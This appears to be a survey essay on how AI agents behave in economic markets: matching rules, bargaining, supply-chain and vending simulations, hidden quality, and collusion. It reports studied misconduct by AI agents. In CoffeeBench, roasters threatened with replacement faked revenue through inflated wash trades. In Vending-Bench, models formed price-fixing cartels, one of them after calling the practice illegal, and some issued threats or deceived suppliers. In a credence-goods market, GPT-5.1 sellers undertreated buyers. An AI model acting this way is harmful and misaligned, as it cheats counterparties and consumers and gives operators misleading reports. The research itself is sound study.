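Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of 30 settings, with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result at least 86% of the time in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds, they reached a stable result no more than 60% of the time in any setting. Negotiation worked better when job seekers could choose whom to approach. The results were then almost always stable in three settings, but in most settings they were stable less than 70% of the time.

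Under deferred acceptance, no job seeker can gain by submitting a false ranking. The models submitted honest rankings about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment with the same instructions and preferences. Under the Boston rule, where acceptances are final at every step and a job seeker can gain by lying, the models lied often and frequently gained from it.

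This is good news for anyone designing markets in advance, because it suggests that agents respond to the incentives in the rules more reliably than people do. But the models may have been partly recalling textbooks, which wouldn't help with a newly invented rule. Their reasoning sometimes named the rule and its best strategy when the instructions had mentioned neither. Honesty is also the best strategy under top trading cycles, a more complicated rule, yet Gemini was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time.

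Rankings also leave out how much a choice matters. If two writing agents both rank the same job first, the rankings don't show that one would add $0.50 more value on that job than on the other, while the second would add only $0.05 more. Prices can show this difference, so an economy of AI providers probably can't rely on matching alone.

### Bargaining over a contract

Large purchases often involve only two parties, who bargain over the terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand there was for its product. The two sides took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

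The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations, and the contracts captured 95.4% of the possible gains before any cost of delay. By that measure they did far better than the traders in the double auction. But the agents were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers in the theoretical model.

In the experiment, gains shrink with each extra round. If they shrank by 10% a round, for example, a deal worth $1.00 in the first round would be worth $0.81 in the third. Overall, delay eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible gains, depending on how fast they shrank. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test and don't claim it measures real losses from delay. Software can complete three rounds in seconds, so the real loss will often be much smaller.

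The least capable group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the most capable. A simple program that checks whether a contract is profitable before the agent signs would catch most of these mistakes.

The way the agents split the gains is harder to fix and matters more for prices. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The split didn't simply follow ability, since Qwen's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models.

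Hayek's cannery could act on the price of tin because the price rose when tin became scarcer. Suppose two search providers have the same costs and demand, but one sells through a Qwen agent and gets a much lower price. A buyer comparing the two prices would learn mostly about how the agents negotiate, rather than about costs or demand. The difference should shrink when many sellers compete, since buyers can refuse to pay more than a rival charges, but Liang and Xu studied only negotiations between pairs of agents.

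Instructions had an even larger effect. Each agent's prompt stated how patient both sides were, and this explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could account for. A company in a hurry can therefore tell its agent to bargain as if the company were patient. If many companies do this, bargaining may take longer for everyone.

### A supply chain run by agents

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more complete economy. Six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. They could post listings, make offers, message each other and buy on credit, and each tried to maximise its own profit. The researchers tested eight models by having each run one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

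Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, averaging $15,925 over three runs. GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, a difference well within the variation between runs. Claude Opus 5.5 came next with $5,577. Three models earned less than a simple program that followed fixed pricing rules, which earned $3,163.

Sonnet's profit came partly from driving down its suppliers' prices. On average, it offered farmers 15% less than they asked, while the other models offered between 2% and 9% less. It paid about $4 a kilogram for unroasted coffee, compared with $5 to $7 for the others.

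| Who ran the tested roaster | That roaster | Rival roaster | Both farms | Both retailers | All six firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,900 | $2,200 | $3,100 | $22,800 | $44,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,400 | $3,500 | $10,500 | $26,000 | $54,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,600 | −$400 | $10,400 | $35,800 | $51,500 |
| Nobody (a program that only waits) | −$2,800 | $15,700 | $700 | $900 | $14,600 |

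Sonnet earned the most of any roaster but did not produce the highest total profit. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead was largely a transfer from the farms. Ranking agents by profit would therefore be a bad way to judge which ones help the market. Total profit is also an incomplete measure of welfare, because it leaves out what coffee drinkers gained from lower prices.

In the bottom row, the tested roaster did nothing, so its rival became the only real buyer of unroasted coffee and the only real seller of roasted coffee. The rival made $15,700, while the farms and retailers made almost nothing. It ran on the same model in every row, so its skill can't explain the difference from the other rows. Some of the drop in total profit must come from idle roasting equipment, but the way profit was divided fits what theory predicts for a monopsony.

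Prices also stopped reflecting the coffee's value when the agents were given a revenue target. In another test, Sugiura and colleagues told both roasters that they would be replaced if they failed to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days, more than any model had managed without a target. In all three runs with GPT-6 Astra at both firms, the roasters sold each other coffee at hugely inflated prices. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so each recorded $30,000 of revenue but gained nothing from the exchange.

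Such trades need a willing partner. Astra also found one in all three runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro and in two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the inflated trades. But anyone who relies on market prices would still have to trust that every operator had added such a sentence.

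### Trade in real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods and real money. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted items, bargained over the company's Slack, and closed deals without asking anyone. The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

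Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, although only one led to real exchanges. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

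The participants didn't seem to notice the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, though, the survey could have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

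This weakens the idea that competition will weed out bad agents. If people can't tell that their agent gets poor prices, they have no reason to replace it. A buyer who pays $65 for a bicycle that could have cost $38 would have to compare many sales to learn that they overpaid. A company that makes thousands of purchases could do this fairly easily, but someone selling an old snowboard could not.

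In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. Patience had a large effect in Liang and Xu's negotiations, but there the negotiators faced a loss from waiting, and both sides knew how patient the other was supposed to be. Project Deal's negotiators faced no such loss, and their aggressive style was just a manner of speaking.

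Project Deal shows that agents can complete ordinary trades with very little guidance. It is much weaker evidence on whether they found the best trades, since Anthropic didn't run a market with human traders for comparison. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, so few of them had any reason to exploit each other.

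Far more money is spent on access to models, which sellers offer at posted prices without haggling. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies this market using data from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models. Its preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity is just above one, meaning that a 10% cut in a model's price raises its use by slightly more than 10%. Buyers therefore respond to prices, as the argument for price signals requires, though a price cut hardly changes the seller's revenue.

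*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by Fradkin on OpenRouter, found that many applications use several models at once, and that some new models mainly take business from rivals while others mainly bring in new use. Models are therefore imperfect substitutes, so a developer can charge more than a rival without losing all its customers. The short-run estimate may also understate how much buyers eventually respond to prices, because a company that has built a product around one model may need months to test and install a cheaper one.

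## Can buyers tell good service from bad?

A low price is a useful signal only if the cheaper work is about as good, as it was with the tin in Hayek's example. A cheap report may come from a more efficient provider or from one that skipped the checking.

### How poor work drives out good

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that hidden quality can destroy a market even when every trade would benefit both sides. Its main example was used cars. Owners know whether their car is a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but buyers don't, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. Many owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low.

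The same thing can happen with AI services. Suppose a good report is worth $1.00 to a buyer and costs the provider $0.60, while a poor one is worth $0.20 and costs $0.05. Four in ten providers do good work. A buyer who can't tell good reports from poor ones gets reports worth an average of 0.4 × $1.00 + 0.6 × $0.20 = $0.52, and won't pay more than that. Good providers would lose at least $0.08 on every report, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only poor work remains, they pay at most $0.20.

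If 100 providers each did one report and everybody could see quality, welfare would be $25, with $16 coming from the good reports and $9 from the poor ones. After the good providers leave, welfare falls to $9.

If half the providers did good work, the average report would be worth $0.60, and the good providers could just afford to stay. But each of them could save $0.55 by doing poor work and still charge the same price, because one provider's work hardly changes the average. Akerlof pointed out that most of the reward for quality in such a market goes to the sellers as a group, rather than to the seller who supplied it.

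When there are many grades of quality, trade can disappear altogether. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, owners sell only cars with a quality of up to 1. Their average quality is 0.5, so they are worth an average of only 0.75 to buyers. If the price falls to 0.75, the best of these cars leave the market, and the rest are worth an average of about 0.56 to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less than that to buyers on average, so none are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

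The argument requires sellers to know more than buyers do. Akerlof noted that trade goes ahead normally if both sides have the same estimate of each car's quality. AI models often misjudge their own chances of success, so sellers share some of the buyers' ignorance. But an operator knows whether it ran a cheap or an expensive model, and whether it paid for any checking.

### How soon a buyer can check

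Hidden quality does the least damage when the buyer can check the work at once. A buyer of code can run tests on delivery and refuse to pay if the code fails, though the tests may miss some faults.

A buyer can't check a forecast until the event happens, and even then one result is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, each must make about 120 forecasts before the better one has a 95% chance of having the better record.

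Advice about what the buyer needs is the hardest to check. Economists call it a credence good, because the buyer has to take it on trust. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three ways for a seller to exploit this trust. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a slow database, which might need a small change or a complete rebuild. Overtreatment means the agent rebuilds the database when a small change would have been enough. The company sees a fast database and can't tell that it paid too much. Undertreatment means the agent makes a small change when the database needed a rebuild, so the company pays for a database that is still slow. Overcharging means the agent makes a small change but bills for a rebuild.

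These problems are common among human experts. Dulleck and colleagues cite an American government survey which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

### Paying for what a buyer can count

A buyer that can't see quality may pay for something it can count instead, such as the number of sources in a report. Suppose a research agent has 10 cents of computing to divide between finding sources and checking that they support its claims. Each cent spent on finding sources adds one source, worth 1 cent to the buyer, while each cent spent on checking adds 3 cents of value that the buyer can't see. If the buyer pays 2 cents per source, the agent spends everything on finding sources and earns 20 cents for work worth 10 cents.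 If it spent everything on checking, the work would be worth 30 cents. Paying more per source wouldn't help, because the agent would still earn nothing for checking.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies this problem for workers who divide their effort among several tasks. A stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the others. This can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

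A fixed fee removes the reason to neglect checking, but it works only if the worker makes some effort without extra pay. Many employees do, and an AI agent may do so because it is instructed to. But the operator of an independent agent keeps whatever it saves on computing, so a fixed fee gives it a reason to switch to a cheaper model. Fixed pay therefore probably suits a company's own agents better than outside providers, which is an argument for central direction where quality is hard to measure.

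### Language models as experts and customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) built a market for credence goods in which GPT-5.1 agents acted as both buyers and sellers. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the sellers knew which. An expensive treatment cost the seller 6 points and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 points and solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, and buyers who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

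The design comes from Dulleck and colleagues, who ran it with 936 students. Both teams varied three rules. Under liability, the seller had to solve the buyer's problem. Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment it received, so the seller had to charge the price of that treatment. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but couldn't see how those sellers had treated anyone else.

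In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability. A seller who charges 3 points for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 point on either, and so has no reason to choose the wrong one. A seller who charges 4 and 7 makes more on the cheap treatment, and so has a reason to provide it even when the buyer needs the expensive one. Careful buyers would avoid that seller, so competition should lead sellers to set prices that earn the same profit on both treatments.

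People didn't behave like this. Dulleck and colleagues found that when each buyer could deal with only one seller, verifiability barely raised the share of buyers who traded, from 45% with no rules to 50%, while liability raised it to 82%. Under verifiability alone, only about 4% of prices had equal margins. When sellers competed, trading produced 13% of the possible gains with no rules, 34% with verifiability and 92% with liability.

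The language models did worse than people in markets that lasted a single round. With no rules, GPT-5.1 sellers without a stated goal always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, and no buyer ever bought from them. Under liability, every buyer bought. Under verifiability, buyers seemed to look only at how low the prices were. They all bought from sellers who charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, but never from sellers who charged about 5 and 9 and earned the same margin on both treatments.

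Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers entered the market. The table compares these longer markets with the human markets with competing sellers. Profits are in points per round.

| Rule | Traders | Buyers who traded | Average price | Big problems undertreated | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | People | 73% | 5.35 | 73% | 2.36 | 1.21 |
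| None | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 77% | 4.66 | 100% | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| None | GPT-5.1, fair sellers | 100% | 4.37 | 2% | −0.01 | 5.55 |
| Reputation | People | 85% | 5.80 | 64% | 2.65 | 0.94 |
| Reputation | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 88% | 4.63 | 87% | 2.17 | 2.87 |
| Reputation | GPT-5.1, fair sellers | 99% | 5.32 | 5% | 0.93 | 4.42 |
| Verifiability | People | 88% | 5.19 | 53% | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| Verifiability | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99% | 2.70 | 100% | 0.69 | 1.33 |
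| Verifiability | GPT-5.1, fair sellers | 94% | 5.80 | 0% | 0.85 | 4.04 |

GPT-5.1 sellers without a stated goal undertreated nearly every big problem, and buyers kept returning as long as prices were low. Some human sellers were honest even when cheating was profitable. Trade was also more concentrated among the models. With no rules, a model seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 for a human seller.

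The sellers' instructions mattered more than the rules. The fair sellers in the table were prompted to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, and they almost never undertreated anyone. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff were nearly as honest, but with no rules they charged so little that they lost 0.82 points a round. An operator has no reason to give its agent an instruction like that.

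Under verifiability, fair sellers earned slightly more than sellers without a stated goal. But Erlei and Meub compared markets where every seller was fair with markets where none was, so they didn't test whether a fair seller could survive among dishonest ones, the situation in Akerlof's argument. An earlier experiment by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), is more encouraging. Human sellers who cared about their buyers could win business from selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose objective buyers could see. In a real market, buyers would also need proof that the published objective was the one in use.

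Some of the profit figures are hard to compare. The human sellers received 1.6 points for staying out, which accounts for about 0.4 of their 2.36 points with no rules, while the GPT-5.1 sellers received nothing for staying out. Luck also seems to have differed between conditions. Erlei and Meub report that reputation lowered total income from 15.2 to 9.8 points a round when sellers were instructed to maximise their own profit. Those sellers gave the cheap treatment almost every time, so a trade helped the buyer only if the problem was small. The published profits imply that 69% of trades without reputation involved small problems, compared with 48% of trades with it. If the share had been 50% in both conditions, total income would have been between 10 and 11 points in each, so the apparent harm from reputation is probably due to chance. The buyers' profits in the table are therefore a poor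 guide to which rule works best, but the undertreatment rates don't have this weakness.

### Agents that are free to default

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studied a simpler kind of cheating, in which a trader takes the goods and delivers nothing in return. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it produced and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods. The agents had no money, so they bartered with a limited set of neighbours. Each agent was told to maximise its own total and ignore everyone else's.

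The market ran for 200 rounds. Ng and Shen added four saboteurs after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The saboteurs always defaulted. The agents could always send messages, and Ng and Shen tested seven mechanisms, each added to messaging on its own. The table gives the average honest agent's total over the 200 rounds.

| Mechanism | How it works | Total |
|---|---|---|
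| Mediator | Carries out both sides of a trade if both agents agree to use it | 1,556 |
| Choice of neighbours | Agents cut links to some traders and request links to others | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Warns, fines and then suspends agents that default often | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No further mechanism | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays the victim 6 points | 1,130 |
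| Public reputation | Everybody sees a score based on each agent's past trades | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing costs 1 point, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Agents kept trading with messages alone, probably because each had a record of how its own partners had behaved and could avoid those that defaulted. Contracts reduced trade from 12,563 exchanges to 2,717. Agents rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they broke 21% of those that came due. With private punishment, the punisher loses points and everyone benefits, so each agent did better to leave it to others.

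Ng and Shen ran each mechanism only once. In a further test, they replaced the scripted saboteurs with language models and tried six sets of instructions. The most harmful instructions reduced the honest agents' total under the mediator by 13%, but the first set raised it by 14%. If runs can differ this much, the small gap between reputation, contracts and messages alone is weak evidence that any of them works better than the others. The mediator's 29% lead over messages alone is more convincing.

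All units of a good in the experiment were identical, so nobody could deliver a bad one. The mediator only had to make both sides deliver, and it charged no fee. The experiment is good evidence about default but provides little evidence about hidden quality, because a mediator that swaps a report for a payment doesn't improve a poor report.

### Reputation

Reputation makes a provider's future income depend on its present work. Suppose a provider known for good reports can charge $0.80 per report, of which $0.20 is profit, and would save $0.55 by doing one report poorly. If buyers always discover poor work and stop buying, the provider must expect at least three more jobs for good work to be more profitable. If buyers discover only half of all poor work, it must expect six, and if they discover one poor report in twenty, it must expect 55. Reputation should therefore protect buyers of code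 much better than buyers of advice, because poor code is easier to discover.

Akerlof saw brand names and chains in a similar way. He noted that American chain restaurants were mostly on highways between cities, where few customers were local. An agent that buys single queries from strangers is in the same position as those customers, and may do best with a well-known provider even if a lesser-known one is better.

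A bad reputation does little harm to a provider that can change its name. Friedman and Resnick argue in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that a good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment. For example, if every new provider had to do its first three reports at cost, a provider that started again under a new name would lose $0.60 of profit, slightly more than it saves by writing one poor report. But honest newcomers would lose this profit too. In Ng and Shen's market, every agent's score started at a perfect 1.0, and a defaulter needed seven defaults in a row to fall below 0.5. This may be one reason the score didn't help.

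Tying each name to a verified owner makes names harder to drop, unless the owner's credentials are false. But a provider can still keep its name and change the model behind it. Suppose a provider gets 980 of its first 1,000 reports right, then switches to a cheaper model that is right 80% of the time. After another 100 reports, its overall record is still 96%. A record of only the latest 100 reports would show 80%, but short records are noisier and give an honest provider less credit for past work.

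### Escrow and warranties

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment until the provider delivers, as in OKX's marketplace. This stops a buyer from taking work without paying and a provider from taking money without working. Escrow adds a fee and ties up the buyer's money. On an average x402 payment of 14 cents, a one-cent fee is 7%.

Escrow alone doesn't reveal quality. If the third party holding the money releases it on delivery, the seller still gets paid for poor work. If the third party waits for the buyer's approval, the buyer can reject good work to avoid paying. Escrow works best when a program can check the work, as with code that has to pass agreed tests.

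A warranty makes the provider pay if its work is poor, which moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. Warranties cost good providers less, so offering one can be a sign of quality, but a refund is often too small to deter poor work. If a report sells for $0.80 and buyers discover half of all poor reports, a poor provider that gives full refunds still makes 0.5 × $0.80 − $0.05 = $0.35 per report, more than an honest one. The payout has to exceed $1.50 before poor work loses money.

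Large payouts make wrong rulings on claims expensive for good providers. If the person or system settling claims wrongly rules against 5% of good reports, a $1.50 payout costs a good provider 7.5 cents a report, over a third of its profit. If the error rate is above about 13%, the provider loses money at that price. It must also have enough money to cover claims, and a provider with 1,000 reports under warranty could owe up to $1,500. A small provider may not have that much in reserve, and a dishonest one can close before the claims arrive.

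In the credence goods experiments, liability worked as a perfect warranty because the program prevented undertreatment at no cost. The results show how much a reliable guarantee is worth, but a real guarantee depends on someone judging whether undertreatment occurred.

### Third-party checking

Buyers can also rely on somebody else to judge the work. In the market where 40% of providers do good work, suppose a checker charges the provider $0.05 a report, passes 90% of good reports and rejects 90% of poor ones, and buyers pay only for reports that pass. A good provider then needs ($0.60 + $0.05) / 0.9 = $0.72 for each report that passes, and buyers will pay up to $0.89, so good providers stay. A poor provider spends $0.10 a report in total and passes one time in ten, so it leaves because it couldn't make a profit even at a price of $1.00.

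A slightly less accurate checker can fail to keep good providers in the market. If it is wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%, reports that pass are worth $0.78 on average, but a good provider needs $0.81, so the good providers leave, as they did when there was no checker.

Two checkers that each miss 10% of poor reports together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if they run on the same model. Checking advice may mean doing the work again, at the full $0.60. A buyer could check one report in ten and make the penalty for a poor one ten times as large, but the provider must be able to pay it.

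Checking is itself a service that buyers struggle to judge. They can test a checker with reports they already know to be good or poor, but this is too expensive for someone who buys a few reports a year. A large platform can spread the cost over all its users. Akerlof warned that power tends to concentrate in private institutions that make up for buyers' inability to see quality. A platform that tests the checkers and keeps every provider's record would have much of the information a central router needs, and could start assigning the work itself.

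## Can providers game the market?

Checking finished work doesn't protect buyers from sellers who fix prices, mislead the buyer's agent about what is on offer, or bid under several names. Any of these can stop prices from reflecting costs, even when every report is good.

### Agreeing not to compete

In the report example, writers A and B bid against each other and push the price of the searched question up to about $0.85, which is the search agent's income. If they agree to bid $0.04 instead, the search agent can't cover its $0.05 cost and leaves, so the writers have nothing to work on. The search agent also leaves when there is only one buyer.

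A better-informed cartel would bid $0.06. The search agent would survive, but it would have no reason to spend another 2 cents on a better search, since the cartel wouldn't pay more for the result.

Cartel members are tempted to cheat. Suppose A and B take turns to win at $0.06, and B makes $0.79 on each of its turns. B could make another $0.78 by bidding $0.07 on one of A's turns. But if A then competed on every report, B would never win again, so cheating pays only if B expects no further turns. Agreements like this can last when the same few providers meet repeatedly.

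### High prices without an agreement

Competition law in most countries bans agreements to fix prices, but it is poorly suited to programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can happen when programs set prices for competing firms by Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each.

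*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models as price-setters in nearly the same market. Two firms sell similar products, and each sets a new price every period after seeing the other's last one. With a unit cost of $1.00, the demand formula implies that under ordinary competition both firms would charge about $1.47 and each would earn about $22 a period. If both charged $1.92, the price that maximizes their combined profit, each would earn about $34.

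Suppose both firms charge $1.92 and one cuts its price to $1.70. It earns about $41 that period, a gain of $7. If the rival responds by charging $1.47 and the first firm has to follow, each then earns $12 less per period than before the cut, so the first firm loses more in one such period than it gained from the cut. Calvano's programs learned to respond in roughly this way without being programmed to punish each other. They answered a price cut with low prices that gradually rose again.

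Many economists doubted that this would matter in practice, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models come already trained. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit and let them write notes to themselves between periods. They gave the agents the last 100 periods of prices, but not the demand formula, and didn't tell them that their rival was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

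In 42 runs of 300 periods each, prices rose above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended heavily on the agents' instructions. Agents told to avoid actions that would undermine profitability earned total profits close to the most that the two firms could have earned together. Prices and profits were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the agents were encouraged to explore aggressive options and told that a lower price usually sells more.

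The agents' notes suggest a reason. When the agents mentioned price wars, they nearly always wanted to avoid them. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent set its price again. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

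Retaliation was mild. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, an agent cut its own by only about one cent in the next period. A firm that knew this would have little to fear from cutting its price, so the agents' caution probably did more than actual punishment to keep prices high.

In the 2026 revision of the paper, the findings also hold with GPT-5.2, when different pricing programs compete, and in first-price auctions, the type that Gemp and colleagues favoured for paying a chain of providers. An operator may also be unaware of the collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a business to collude, the answer was no.

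### When the agents can talk

Agents that can write to each other often reach explicit agreements. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, agents negotiated price floors and took turns at the profitable trades, although their instructions did not suggest it. Of the games played by Grok 4, 75% scored 7 or more for illegality, compared with 51% for o3 and 36% for Claude Opus 4 (all 2025 models). Sellers can also divide up products instead of fixing prices, as agents did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024).

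The company Andon Labs has tested newer models with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. Claude Fable 5 reversed this improvement. In five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

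In one game, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal, then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization". In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Inc. Russia. It also sold goods wholesale to its rivals, offered them discounts only if they kept retail prices at the level it set, and threatened a price war if they refused.

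The newest results are better on collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none among those three models, though all of them deceived their suppliers. For example, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. The results cover only four games, so they are weak evidence that collusion has gone away. Behavior shows no steady trend from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5, so an operator can't assume that a new version will behave like the last one.

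### Why some cartels fail

Several of the Arena's cartels failed because their members cheated. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15 a bottle for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. As soon as they agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Inc. Russia adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price the next day, Sol complained to the game's management and asked it to punish Opus.

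TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Management had an address for complaints but never acted on them, so no model could get an agreement enforced. The goal also encouraged cheating, because each model had to make more money than the others, and a cartel that enriches every member equally doesn't help with that. Real sellers mostly care about their own profit, so their cartels may be more stable. The models also knew they were in a simulation.

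Sellers find it harder to keep prices high when they have more competitors and customers compare prices closely. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this with five firms that sold the same product to about 30 customers a day for a simulated year. Each unit cost the firm $1.00, and overhead was $2 a day. Each customer looked at a random selection of firms and bought from the cheapest.

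If the five firms start at the same price and each customer looks at only one, each firm gets about 20% of the customers, and cutting its price by a cent wins it no more. If each customer compares three firms, the cheapest firm is among them 60% of the time and wins all of those sales. If customers compare all five, it wins every sale.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after undercutting each other, often by pricing below cost. The surviving Gemini firms then charged an average of $3.42 and the surviving GPT-5.4 firms $3.69, so customers were worse off too. All the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived, charging $1.94.

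Karten and colleagues conclude that language models tend towards ruinous price wars rather than collusion. This doesn't necessarily contradict Fish and colleagues, whose markets had two sellers with slightly different products, so a seller gained less by undercutting its rival. Fish's agents also saw 100 periods of history, while Karten's saw three days, too few to learn much about how rivals respond.

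Some of the bankruptcies may come from the market's harsh rules. When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% went bankrupt even when every firm was told never to sell below cost. Under the profit formula, each firm also loses 5% of its cash every day. This would halve an idle firm's cash in two weeks, so a firm could go bankrupt without ever selling at a loss.

To prevent these crashes, Karten and colleagues trained a small model to hold its price. The price settled near $2.00, and the survival rate rose from 21% to 87% during training. But a cartel also needs sellers that won't match their rivals' price cuts, so training agents to avoid price wars could inadvertently teach them to keep prices high.

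### Misleading the buyer's agent

A provider can also win business by influencing the agent that chooses between offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a study led by Microsoft, tested how well buyers' agents choose in a simulated market. The markets had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent, and the customers wanted to order from Mexican restaurants or hire building contractors.

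A customer asked for one to three items and one or two other features, such as parking. The customer's agent searched the listings, messaged businesses, received proposals and paid for one. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $20 on average, an agent that found everything for $18 gained $22 for its customer, while one that paid $18 at a restaurant without the required parking cost its customer $18.

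Bansal and colleagues compared the agents with simple rules for choosing a business. The table ranks these choices by what they take into account.

| Choice | Right items | Right features | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random business with the right menu | yes | no | no |
| Cheapest business with the right menu | yes | no | yes |
| Random business that meets every requirement | yes | yes | no |
| Cheapest business that meets every requirement (the best possible) | yes | yes | yes |

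With an ordinary text search, agents built on the leading commercial models produced more total gain for customers than either rule that ignored features. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. So the agents were good at learning facts by asking, and lost most of their potential gains in the search. Smaller models varied more, and Qwen3-14B often stopped before paying or bought things without comparing them.

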